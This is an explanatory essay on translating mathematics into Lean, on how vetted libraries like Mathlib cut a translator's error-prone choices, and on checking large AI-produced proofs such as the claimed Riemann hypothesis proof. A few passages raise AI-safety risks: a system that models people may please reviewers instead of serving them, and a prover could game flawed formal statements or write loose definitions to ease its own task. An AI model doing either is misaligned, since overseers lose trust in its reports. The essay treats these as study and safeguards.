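# Replacing a capable translator with curated formal libraries and domain-specific languages

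## How a library or a restricted language can do part of a translator's work

Many of the strongest automated reasoning systems work only on problems written in a formal language, where every symbol has one fixed meaning and a computer can check every step. People ask their questions in ordinary language, so a *translator*, which may be a person, a program or a language model, must first turn the question into a formal statement. The *solver* is the system that then works on this statement, without access to the original question.

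Translating well requires knowing the subject, the formal language, and what people usually mean when they leave things out. One way to manage with a less capable translator is to put much of that knowledge into a library beforehand. Experts write and check the definitions, and the translator only has to choose the right ones and combine them.

### Why anyone would want a weak translator

Strong translators already exist. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, as a practical reality of 2026. One example is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to 13 million lines in 11 days. The case for a weak translator therefore comes from AI safety, not from a shortage of strong ones.

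Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons to be wary of powerful AI systems that model people. The main one is that their work is harder to audit. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network that looks good to its reviewers. If the system models transport but not people, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also models the reviewers accurately, it may have found a design that appeals to them more than it benefits the city. A second reason is that a faulty system is better able to manipulate people if it models them, and the worst outcomes seem to require information about what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard these arguments as decisive, but they would like to see more work on systems without human models, and they give theorem proving as an example of a task such systems could do.

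Somebody still has to write the task down. Kumar and Garrabrant want this done by people alone or by systems that do not model people, and they concede that it is hard to see how to automate it under that condition. They do not ask for a weak translator, but their argument extends easily to that request. A language model that can guess what a person means by a vague sentence has a model of people, so using a very capable one to translate tasks for the solver brings back much of what the arrangement was supposed to keep out. A translator simple enough for people to follow everything it does would bring back much less.

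The solver, by contrast, can be as strong as anyone likes, at least as far as its proofs go. Tegmark and Omohundro point out in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that proofs are easy to check. The check does not cover the translation. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn fellow mathematicians that a certificate shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the statement means what they think it means. This second property, *faithfulness*, depends on the translator and on whoever reads the translation. Even in the Fermat project, mathematicians supplied the formal target statements, as Jana, Hoang and colleagues note in *AIProver* (2026).

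A library weakens the safety case a little. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who set it. A large library of definitions, with names and comments written by people, presumably carries more. Engineers could remove the names and comments before giving the library to the solver, but it would still show which concepts people found worth defining.

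### Lean, Mathlib and domain-specific languages

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks a proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. In a Lean theorem, the hypotheses come first, followed by a colon and the conclusion. Everything in the theorem has a *type*. The number 1, for instance, can be a natural number or a real number, and the statement has to determine which.

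A formal definition introduces a new name and fixes its meaning in terms of existing names. A *formal library* is a shared collection of such definitions and theorems about them, which new statements can refer to by name. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count.

Mathlib's entry for prime numbers is an example of a *vetted definition*, one that experts have checked against the concept it should capture. Mathlib defines `Nat.Prime` as "irreducible", a notion from general algebra that few people meet when they first learn about primes. A separate theorem, `Nat.prime_def`, proves that this is equivalent to the school definition of a prime as a number of at least 2 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Anyone who doubts the definition can read the theorem instead. The theorem used to be called `Nat.prime_def_lt''`. Eugster (2024), in *rename Nat.prime_def_lt''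 to Nat.prime_def*, came across it while writing a tutorial and proposed its current, plainer name. This small change helps because a translator looking for a term will often have little to go on except its name.

A *domain-specific language* is a formal language limited to the objects and relations of one field. Chess notation, for example, can record any legal move but cannot express anything outside chess. This restriction lets the translator choose from a short list of terms instead of a library of 100,000 entries. However, a Lean user who finds no suitable term can build one from simpler parts, while a user of chess notation cannot.

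The idea that curated data can replace some skill with language predates today's language models. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) argued that a large curated store of structured data, like the one at the centre of the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha, could replace much of the language processing in such systems. They were also interested in computer algebra systems as narrow "oracles" for mathematics, but saw a risk that a flaw that is harmless while people use the tool for its own purpose could become dangerous once a more general AI system can exploit it.

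### One theorem, written twice

Take the request "every prime of the form 4k+1 is a sum of two squares". With Mathlib's terms it becomes:

```lean
theorem two_squares (q : ℕ) (hq : Nat.Prime q) (h : q % 4 = 1) :
    ∃ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = q
```

In words: let q be a natural number, suppose that q is prime and leaves remainder 1 on division by 4; then there are natural numbers a and b whose squares add up to q. Here is the same request with nothing but basic arithmetic and logic:

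```lean
theorem two_squares_spelled_out (q : ℕ)
    (h1 : 2 ≤ q)
    (h2 : ∀ m : ℕ, (∃ c : ℕ, q = m * c) → m = 1 ∨ m = q)
    (h3 : ∃ k : ℕ, q = 4 * k + 1) :
    ∃ a b : ℕ, a * a + b * b = q
```

The lines `h1` and `h2` replace the single term `Nat.Prime`. They require q to be at least 2 and every m that divides q to be either 1 or q. We can compare the two versions by counting the translator's choices, which are the places where Lean would also have accepted something different.

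| Part of the request | Choices with Mathlib's terms | Choices when spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of number q is | 1 | 1 |
| "prime" | 1 | 8 |
| "of the form 4k+1" | 1 | 2 |
| "a sum of two squares" | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 13 |

The eight choices for "prime" are the lower bound of 2, the range of m, the "if … then", which number divides which, the range of c, the exception for 1, the exception for q, and the "or" between the two exceptions. Someone else might count ten or twenty choices in all rather than thirteen, but the columns would still differ, and nearly all of the difference comes from the word "prime".

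Mistakes in that word are easy to make and hard to see. If the translator forgets the exception for q, no q of 2 or more can satisfy the hypotheses, because every number divides itself. The theorem is then true only because it applies to nothing, and a solver will prove it at once. If the translator instead forgets the lower bound, 1 counts as a prime. The theorem is still true, since 1 = 4·0 + 1 and 1 = 1² + 0², but it differs slightly from the one in the request. Lean would accept either version without an error.

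With the library term, the translator cannot make these mistakes, because Mathlib's contributors have already made the eight decisions. Everyone who has used `Nat.Prime` since has had a chance to find an error in them.

### A simple model of errors

If a statement takes n independent choices, each right with probability p, the whole statement is right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is about 95% for five choices, 88% for thirteen and 67% for forty.

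The basic argument for curation is that cutting the number of choices helps a weaker translator more, because each of its choices is less reliable. At p = 0.9, it gets the five-choice version of the theorem right 59% of the time and the thirteen-choice version only 25%.

Primes are also a mild case, because their definition depends only on basic arithmetic. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems and other entries from 103 graduate textbooks and traced which earlier notions each one uses. An entry refers to 3.69 mathematical objects on average. The definitions of those objects refer to further objects, and for the median entry the longest such chain has 17 steps. If each definition in a chain of 17 took eight choices, as "prime" does, spelling out the chain would take 136 choices, and at p = 0.99 the result would be right about a quarter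 of the time. The figure of eight is a guess based on one example. Still, a translator with all those notions in its library would need only a few choices for the same entry.

The choices are probably not independent, as pⁿ assumes. A translator that has misunderstood the request will tend to get several choices wrong together, which makes fully correct statements more common than pⁿ predicts. In the extreme case, where the forty choices are either all right or all wrong, the statement is right 99% of the time instead of 67%. The model also uses the same p for every choice, although picking one name out of 100,000 may well be harder than remembering to write "or". Eight independent choices at 0.99 are all right 92% of the time, so the single choice of `Nat.Prime` is still better if the translator gets it right more often than that.

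With a library, a translator can pick an existing term that has the wrong meaning, an error that can't occur when everything is spelled out. Besides `Nat.Prime`, Mathlib has a more general `Prime`, which applies to many number systems. The two agree on the natural numbers, but over the integers `Prime` is also true of some negative numbers, including −3. If a translator lets q be an integer and writes `Prime q`, the theorem that every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares becomes false, because −3 = 4·(−1) + 1 and no two squares add up to −3. The false version nevertheless reads more like the English than the correct one does. One choice can also lead to another, since Lean rejects `Nat.Prime q` once q is an integer, and `Prime q` is the obvious thing to try next. A user would be suspicious if the solver reported a counterexample to a known theorem, but could mistake the same report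 on an open question for a discovery.

Errors like this occur in practice. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a well-known collection of formal competition problems, reports that some of the collection's faulty statements used the wrong Mathlib function. On ShadowBench, a set of research-level statements that Jana and colleagues cite, Lean accepted 61.8% of the best agent's translations, but only 11.2% matched the original in meaning.

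### Which of the translator's tasks a library could take over

The translator must understand the request, resolve its ambiguities, choose formal terms, combine them into a statement, and notice when a term it needs does not exist. A library helps far more with some of these tasks than with others.

A library helps most with choosing terms. If it has every notion in the request, the translator needs only *shallow translation*, which means selecting and combining existing terms. Language models sometimes invent terms anyway. In a sample of 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, 47.3% came from theorems or definitions that do not exist in Mathlib, according to *Construction-Verification* (2026). These mistakes do little harm, because Lean rejects an unknown name and the model can try again. A program could prevent them by offering the translator only names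 that exist, which is easiest in a domain-specific language with a short vocabulary. Neither measure stops the translator from choosing an existing name that is wrong, such as `Prime` where `Nat.Prime` was right.

Lean gives only partial help with combining. Its types rule out nonsense such as a prime triangle, but they do not reveal a missing condition. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts reviewed 100 machine-written statements and found missing or superfluous concepts and conditions, faulty logic (an "if" where the problem meant "if and only if") and type errors. Of these, only the type errors are the kind Lean itself would flag.

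A library can take over the combining completely only if it already contains the whole statement. Mathlib contains the two-squares theorem. An older version stated it for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, as in the request. The current version covers every prime that does not leave remainder 3, which adds the case 2 = 1² + 1². To use this theorem in place of the request, a translator would still have to see that it implies the request. It is safer to write down what the person asked and leave that step to the solver.

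Ambiguity is harder to handle, because a library's conventions often settle it without anyone noticing. Lean's natural numbers include 0. This makes no difference to the two-squares theorem, since no prime is itself a square, but it determines whether 9 is a sum of two squares, because the only way to write 9 as one is 3² + 0². In Mathlib, the logarithm of 0 is 0 and so is any number divided by 0, which is convenient for proofs but can lead to mistranslation. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a translator who writes the square root of x as exp(½ log x), which is correct for every positive x but gives 1 instead of 0 at x = 0.

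The translator still has to work out what the person wants. Someone who asks about primes of the form 4k+1 may want to know that every such prime is a sum of two squares, or may want a fast way to find the squares. Both formal statements are easy to write with Mathlib's terms, but the library's definitions don't help the translator tell which one the person meant.

The remaining task is noticing that a term is missing. Experts and language models worked together on the translations for *MathAdv* (2026), a collection of problems for testing theorem provers. Some candidate problems in Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces, were postponed because Mathlib lacks the specialized definitions. They fell outside the library's *coverage*, the share of requests in a field that it can express. A library can help reveal such gaps, since a failed search for a name is a useful warning. But there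 is no warning if the search returns a similar notion and the translator uses it instead. A rule against inventing terms does not prevent this substitution and may encourage it.

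## Stating the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups

The Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups can each be stated in a sentence or two of English for readers who know the terms. By November 2026 all three had also been stated formally in Lean. Mathlib already had the definitions needed for the Riemann hypothesis. It lacked some of those needed for the other two, so the people or AI systems that stated them needed thousands of lines of extra definitions.

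Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses both kinds of case in the Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post lists four questions to ask before trusting a theorem that Lean has checked. The first, which a computer cannot answer, is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one.

### One definition in Mathlib

The Riemann zeta function, ζ, takes a complex number s as its input. If the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. For other values of s the sum does not converge, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to every complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the other zeros have real part ½. Here is Mathlib's definition,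 spread over several lines and with a label added to each condition:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)
    (is_zero : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (not_trivial : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (not_one : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

`Prop` is Lean's type for statements, so the first line names a statement without asserting that it is true. The second line means "for every complex number s", and the next three lines are conditions, each with its label before the colon.

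The first condition is that ζ(s) = 0. The second is that no natural number n satisfies s = −2(n + 1). Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so this excludes exactly the trivial zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is that s is not 1. The conclusion, on the last line, is that the real part of s is ½. Here `1 / 2` means one half because `s.re` is a real number, whereas for natural numbers Lean would round it down to 0.

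Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time and uses Lean to prove the effect of each removal. Without the second condition, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 does not have real part ½. Removing the third makes no difference, though showing this took some work.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain why Mathlib's ζ has a value at 1, where the mathematical function has none. A Lean function must be defined everywhere, and nobody chose this value; it results from how ζ is constructed. The construction starts from a function that is well behaved everywhere and subtracts 1/s and 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 the second term is 1/0, which Lean sets to 0, and the remaining steps turn the result into some number.

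Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not include the condition s ≠ 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that the value Mathlib assigns to ζ(1) might be 0. In that case 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. After "a lengthy and quite delicate computation", Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, so the first version was correct, but only by luck. Mathlib's current version includes the condition, so readers don't need the computation to check the statement.

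The remaining term, `riemannZeta`, is constructed using an integral that few readers would recognize as ζ. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* also proves that `riemannZeta s` equals the familiar sum whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. A reader who understands the two theorems therefore knows that `riemannZeta` is the right function without following its construction, just as a reader who doubts Mathlib's definition of a prime can check `Nat.prime_def`.

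Even the theorem about the sum depends on a convention. The sum starts at n = 0, and the extra term 1/0ˢ is harmless only because Lean gives it the value 0. Mathlib also has a version that avoids this by using n + 1 in place of n.

All this took experts a good deal of work. In *Riemann zeta*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Loeffler (2023) announced about 800 lines of code for the extension of ζ and its main symmetry. Loeffler and Stoll's line counts for the later project add up to roughly 7,500, including almost 1,000 for a theorem about primes that is not needed to state the Riemann hypothesis. A translator now only has to find the name `RiemannHypothesis`, which a keyword search could do.

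### Matching 17 million lines to the definition

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's language model Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that the files contain no comments and that Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument. Reading all of the code was not a practical way to find out what it proved.

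The main file contains a theorem called `riemannHypothesis`, whose statement is `RiemannHypothesis`. This isn't enough to show that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. The statement could have a different meaning if another file redefined one of the terms or someone altered the underlying copy of Mathlib. The proof could also depend on an additional *axiom*, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof.

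To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short second file, the *challenge*, which states the theorems with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of the proofs. The challenge imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's files can affect what `RiemannHypothesis` means there. A program called Comparator then checks the proof against the challenge. Users give it both files, the theorem names and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Comparator confirms that the theorems in the two files are the same, including the definitions they rest on, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.

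Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documented the checks on the day of the release. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second comparison program, con-leche, found that all five of the release's main theorems matched the challenge. It accepted 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) for the challenge and about 1.47 million for the full proof. The few lines a reader sees in the challenge rest on tens of thousands of declarations that Mathlib's contributors had already written and reviewed. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that both programs had confirmed the match and that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition.

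The same challenge works for any other proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version passed the full Comparator run a day later. The text of the five statements had not changed, so nobody had to learn to read new ones.

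The two releases use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that some of the lower-level definitions differ and that he had not formally checked the versions for equivalence. It would be very surprising if this mattered for ζ, but a statement written in library terms can change its meaning when the library changes, even if nobody edits the statement.

Mathlib's ready-made definition also covers only one of the five theorems. Another restates that one, and the other three are about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Those three needed new statements that combine Mathlib's terms. This is shallow translation, and each statement is only two or three lines long, but mistakes are still possible. Two of them require the real part of s to be greater than 0. If the condition were "at least 0" instead, both would be false, because some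 of these functions have zeros with real part 0.

### When the definitions are missing

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Topologists attach to each shape *cohomology classes*, which roughly record its holes. Some of these classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. The conjecture is that every class satisfying a certain condition is a combination of such classes with rational coefficients. Stating it requires the *cycle class map*, which takes each smaller shape to its class, and Mathlib does not have this map.

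Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean. In November 2026, a proposed addition contained a statement of the Hodge conjecture. Buzzard reports that this statement relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

It is hard to know how many of those lines contain a choice that could be wrong without causing an error in Lean. If one line in twenty did, there would be 500 such choices. If errors were independent, a translator that got each choice right 99% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting the whole statement right. For a 95% chance, it would need to be right 99.99% of the time. The real odds should be better, because authors can test their definitions by proving things about them, as Loeffler and Stoll did. But this testing adds work, and it is work for a library author rather than a simple translator.

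The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem on a different scale. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the complete list:

- the cyclic groups of prime order
- the alternating groups on at least five symbols
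- 16 infinite families "of Lie type"
- 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of these families

Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification on 26 October 2026. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

The final statement is five lines long and depends on definitions in Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI systems write and review. According to Buzzard, its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, of which around 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. These include the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Anyone who wants to know exactly what Axiom proved would have to check those 5,600 lines, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

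According to Lean's reference manual, a check is meaningful only if the formal statement is faithful and readers trust whoever wrote the imported libraries. Readers can rely on Mathlib's reviewers for the Riemann hypothesis, but for the simple groups they have to rely on AI systems or do the checking themselves. A system that can define all 26 sporadic groups is also far from the simple translator that the safety argument requires.

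### Whether a proof shows that the definitions are right

According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence "by far" for the simple-groups statement is that Axiom's system proved it. Many mistakes in the definitions would make the statement false, and a false statement has no proof if Lean's logic and checkers are sound.

For example, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements and can be defined as the group generated by two rearrangements of 11 objects. Suppose an AI system swaps two numbers when copying one of these rearrangements. The two would then probably generate all 39,916,800 rearrangements of the 11 objects. Lean would accept the definition, but M₁₁ would be missing from the list. Since M₁₁ is a finite simple group, the classification as stated would be false, and nobody could prove it.

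The 26 sporadic groups are all different, and none belongs to an infinite family. If the families are right and each sporadic entry in Tau Ceti defines one particular group, then by this reasoning each of the 26 groups must match a different one of the 26 entries. The only mistake still possible is that some of the groups' names are swapped.

However, the argument does not work for mistakes that make the list too long. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the theorem as showing that every finite simple group is on the list, which does not require everything on the list to be simple. If someone forgot the words "at least five symbols", the list would also contain the alternating group on four symbols, which is not simple, but the theorem would still be true and its proof would work.

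A more serious mistake of this kind would be to define a Lie-type family so loosely that it also included a sporadic group. The proof could then skip the part of the classification that deals with that group. At the extreme, a family that included every finite group would make the theorem trivial. The 43.1 million lines are good evidence against the extreme case, since a trivial theorem would not need them, but they are weak evidence against a smaller error, such as the inclusion of one sporadic group.

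A proof rules out mistakes that make a statement false, but not mistakes that make it easier to prove. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit an oversight in the formal version of a conjecture and prove something that looks similar but is much easier. The risk is presumably greater if the same system writes the definitions and searches for the proof, because it could then make its own task easier by getting the definitions wrong.

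Trying to prove a theorem can still reveal mistakes. Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve, along with many smaller problems such as errors in tables and missing hypotheses. If someone had copied a definition from a faulty table, the proof might have got stuck there too.

Proving that each listed group is simple also tests whether a list is too long. A participant in a Zulip Chat Archive (2024) discussion expected that defining the sporadic groups in Lean would be easy and that proving anything about the definitions would be much harder. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) has since constructed 15 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proved how many elements each group has and that it is simple.

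With few exceptions, a finite simple group's number of elements determines which group it is. The main exception is two of the Lie-type families, which Höhn tells apart by counting types of *involutions*, symmetries that have no effect when applied twice. Such proofs catch the mistakes that a proof of the classification would miss. For example, no one can prove that the alternating group on four symbols is simple, because it isn't.

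Höhn's list omits ten of the 16 Lie-type families and 11 sporadic groups, including the largest, the Monster. To use the groups it does include as a check on Axiom's theorem, someone would also have to prove that they are the same as Tau Ceti's.

The definition of ζ has passed a different kind of test. The Riemann hypothesis is known to be equivalent to Robin's inequality, which states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields this inequality, and that the combined result also passed Comparator.

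The inequality contains no ζ and no complex numbers, so a reader needs much less mathematics to check its statement. If a flaw in Mathlib's ζ made the hypothesis easy to prove, it would be very strange for such a strong result about divisors to follow. The Hodge statement has no comparable support, because the proposal was for a statement without a proof.

### Correct definitions in a wrong statement

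A translator can also use only well-tested terms and still combine them wrongly. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a faulty version of it, which is equivalent to this one:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the statement is that for every natural number n that is at least 3, and for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. All the symbols have their usual definitions, and Lean compiles the file without errors. But the statement is false because ℕ includes 0, which allows counterexamples such as 0³ + 0³ = 0³ and 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

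Adding the conditions a ≠ 0, b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 0 fixes the statement. Mathlib already has a correct version called `FermatLastTheorem`, without the "s" after "Fermat", so a translator that looked for the whole theorem first would have avoided the problem. Buzzard expects any mathematician who is competent in Lean to see the mistake. The mistake is also fairly safe, because a solver will either fail to prove the statement or return a counterexample that contains zeros.

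A similar trap is much harder to see. Every *number field*, a number system made by adding certain roots of polynomials to the rational numbers, has its own zeta function. The extended Riemann hypothesis is the corresponding claim about all these functions, which Mathlib defines as `NumberField.dedekindZeta`. A translator could take the vetted `RiemannHypothesis`, replace `riemannZeta` with that, and expect to be nearly finished.

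Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* explains why the hypothesis would be provably false if stated with Mathlib's `dedekindZeta`. Mathlib defines this function only as an infinite sum, without extending it to values of s where the sum does not converge. Lean gives the sum the value 0 there, which produces a "zero" at s = ¾, for instance, off the line with real part ½. For the field of rational numbers, the Dedekind and Riemann zeta functions are the same, but Mathlib's terms for them disagree at this point.

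DeepMind is leaving the extended hypothesis out of its collection until Mathlib has the extended function. `dedekindZeta` correctly defines the sum, but a translator may be misled by relying on the name, because the names of the two functions don't show that only one includes the extension.

Sometimes the Lean code does not contain the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

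OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete, so the 38 cases aren't evidence that translators make mistakes 13% of the time. They do show that the presence of Lean code proves little by itself. Comparator would have caught the difference only if someone had first written a challenge file stating the paper's main theorem, which also requires translation.

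Reading a statement is much quicker than writing a proof, and people can get better at it. Liehr and colleagues found it effective to practise with a game in which a language model gave them two Lean versions of a theorem, one straight from Mathlib and one with a subtle error that they had to find. The game works because players can trust the Mathlib version, but most of the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti have no trusted version to compare against yet.

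## Experiments that hand language models the definitions they need

If vetted definitions can replace some of a translator's skill, a language model should translate more accurately when given the definitions a statement needs, and a weak model should gain more than a strong one. Researchers call finding those definitions and giving them to the translator *dependency retrieval*. Several groups have run the same model with and without it, so there is good evidence on whether it helps. There is less evidence on whether it helps weak models more, because most comparisons of strong and weak models also change what the models can look up.

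### Measuring faithfulness

A translation that Lean accepts can be unfaithful in ways that are hard to see. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent had to state that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, much as it defines 1/0 as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's version without containing the identity. Three human reviewers disagreed about the translation's faithfulness, grading it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

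If a trusted Lean version of the statement already exists, a program can compare the translation with it. BEq+, a measure by Poiroux and colleagues, counts the translation as correct if a fixed set of automatic proof steps can prove each statement from the other. The steps have to be simple, because any two true theorems imply each other in ordinary logic. With a strong enough prover, "there are infinitely many primes" would count as a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

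But BEq+ misses correct translations when the equivalence is hard to prove. *Beyond Compilation* applied a related check to 183 pairs of translations that had already passed its other tests. The two translations in each pair came from the same statement. The check confirmed that the translations were equivalent in 113 pairs and left the other 70 pairs undecided.

When there is no trusted version, researchers usually ask another language model to judge the translation. In *Beyond Compilation*, a translation passes if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 sampled translations. It was more often too strict than too lenient. People confirmed about 96% of its acceptances but only 77–81% of its rejections.

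A score from BEq+ and a score from a judge are therefore not comparable, even on the same set of problems.

### A library the models had hardly seen

Language models are trained on a lot of Mathlib, so it is hard to tell how much seeing its definitions again helps them. ConNF, a test set that Liu and colleagues compiled in 2025, largely avoids this problem because its 961 theorems come from a Lean library that is not part of Mathlib. The library has 1,348 formal objects and checks a proof by Holmes and Wilshaw that New Foundations, an alternative set theory by the philosopher W. V. Quine, is consistent.

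Liu and colleagues produced the English requests from the Lean theorems, so the library can express all of them. This makes ConNF a nearly ideal case for shallow translation.

Zhang, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used ConNF to test a method with four steps:

1. *Decompose.* A language model splits the request into descriptions of single concepts, about six per request, and guesses how Lean might write each one. For a prime of the form 4t + 3, the guess is `Nat.Prime p` together with `p % 4 = 3`.
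2. *Retrieve.* A search model converts each description and each library entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each description, it returns the entry with the most similar list.
3. *Illustrate.* A program picks up to three library theorems that use the retrieved definitions. It starts with the theorem that uses the most of them, then takes the one that uses the most of those still missing, and so on. If there is a tie, it prefers the theorem that most resembles the request.
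4. *Formalize.* The language model receives the request, the definitions and the example theorems in both English and Lean, and writes the formal statement.

The table gives the percentage of statements that three large general-purpose models from 2025 translated correctly on the first attempt, according to BEq+. "Ordinary retrieval" means searching with the whole request and showing the model the five best matches. "Reference definitions" are the definitions that the trusted Lean version uses, which a perfect search would find.

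| Test set | Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | DRIFT | Reference definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConNF | GPT-4.1 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 54.8 | 48.3 |
| ConNF | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 44.2 |
| ConNF | Claude Opus 4 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 60.4 | 50.4 |
| ProofNet | GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| ProofNet | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 21.9 |
| ProofNet | Claude Opus 4 | 17.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 26.2 |
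| MiniF2F | GPT-4.1 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
| MiniF2F | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| MiniF2F | Claude Opus 4 | 31.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 35.3 |

On ConNF, access to the library mattered far more than the choice of model. The best score without it was 8.5%, and the worst with DRIFT was 46.7%. Splitting up the request did not help on its own. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.6% and 5.9% when they received only the descriptions from the first step, slightly less than with no help.

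GPT-4.1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3.1 without retrieval but better with it. Recalling Lean's libraries from memory and using unfamiliar definitions seem to be different skills, and a translator that depends on a curated library mainly needs the second.

The gains were much smaller on ProofNet, which has 374 theorems from undergraduate textbooks. These theorems need an average of 3.4 Mathlib entries each, nearly as many as ConNF's theorems need from their own library, but the models had already learned many of those entries. MiniF2F's 224 competition-style problems need fewer than one entry for every two problems, so there was little to retrieve. The extra text could even hurt performance. With ten attempts per problem, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 27.2% of MiniF2F without retrieval and 24.6% with DRIFT.

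With the reference definitions, the models did much better on ConNF than on ProofNet, even though ConNF's mathematics is more advanced. One likely reason is that ConNF's English came from the Lean code, so its wording follows the library's terms closely. ProofNet's textbook statements leave more for the reader to fill in, and a list of definitions doesn't help with that. BEq+ may also miss more correct translations on ProofNet, because Mathlib often has several ways to express the same thing.

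### Why definitions need examples

A definition determines what a term means, but a translator also needs to know how to write statements with it. Mathlib's `ZMod n` is the system of whole numbers modulo n, so `ZMod 12` works like the hours on a clock. Its definition begins like this:

```lean
def ZMod : ℕ → Type
```

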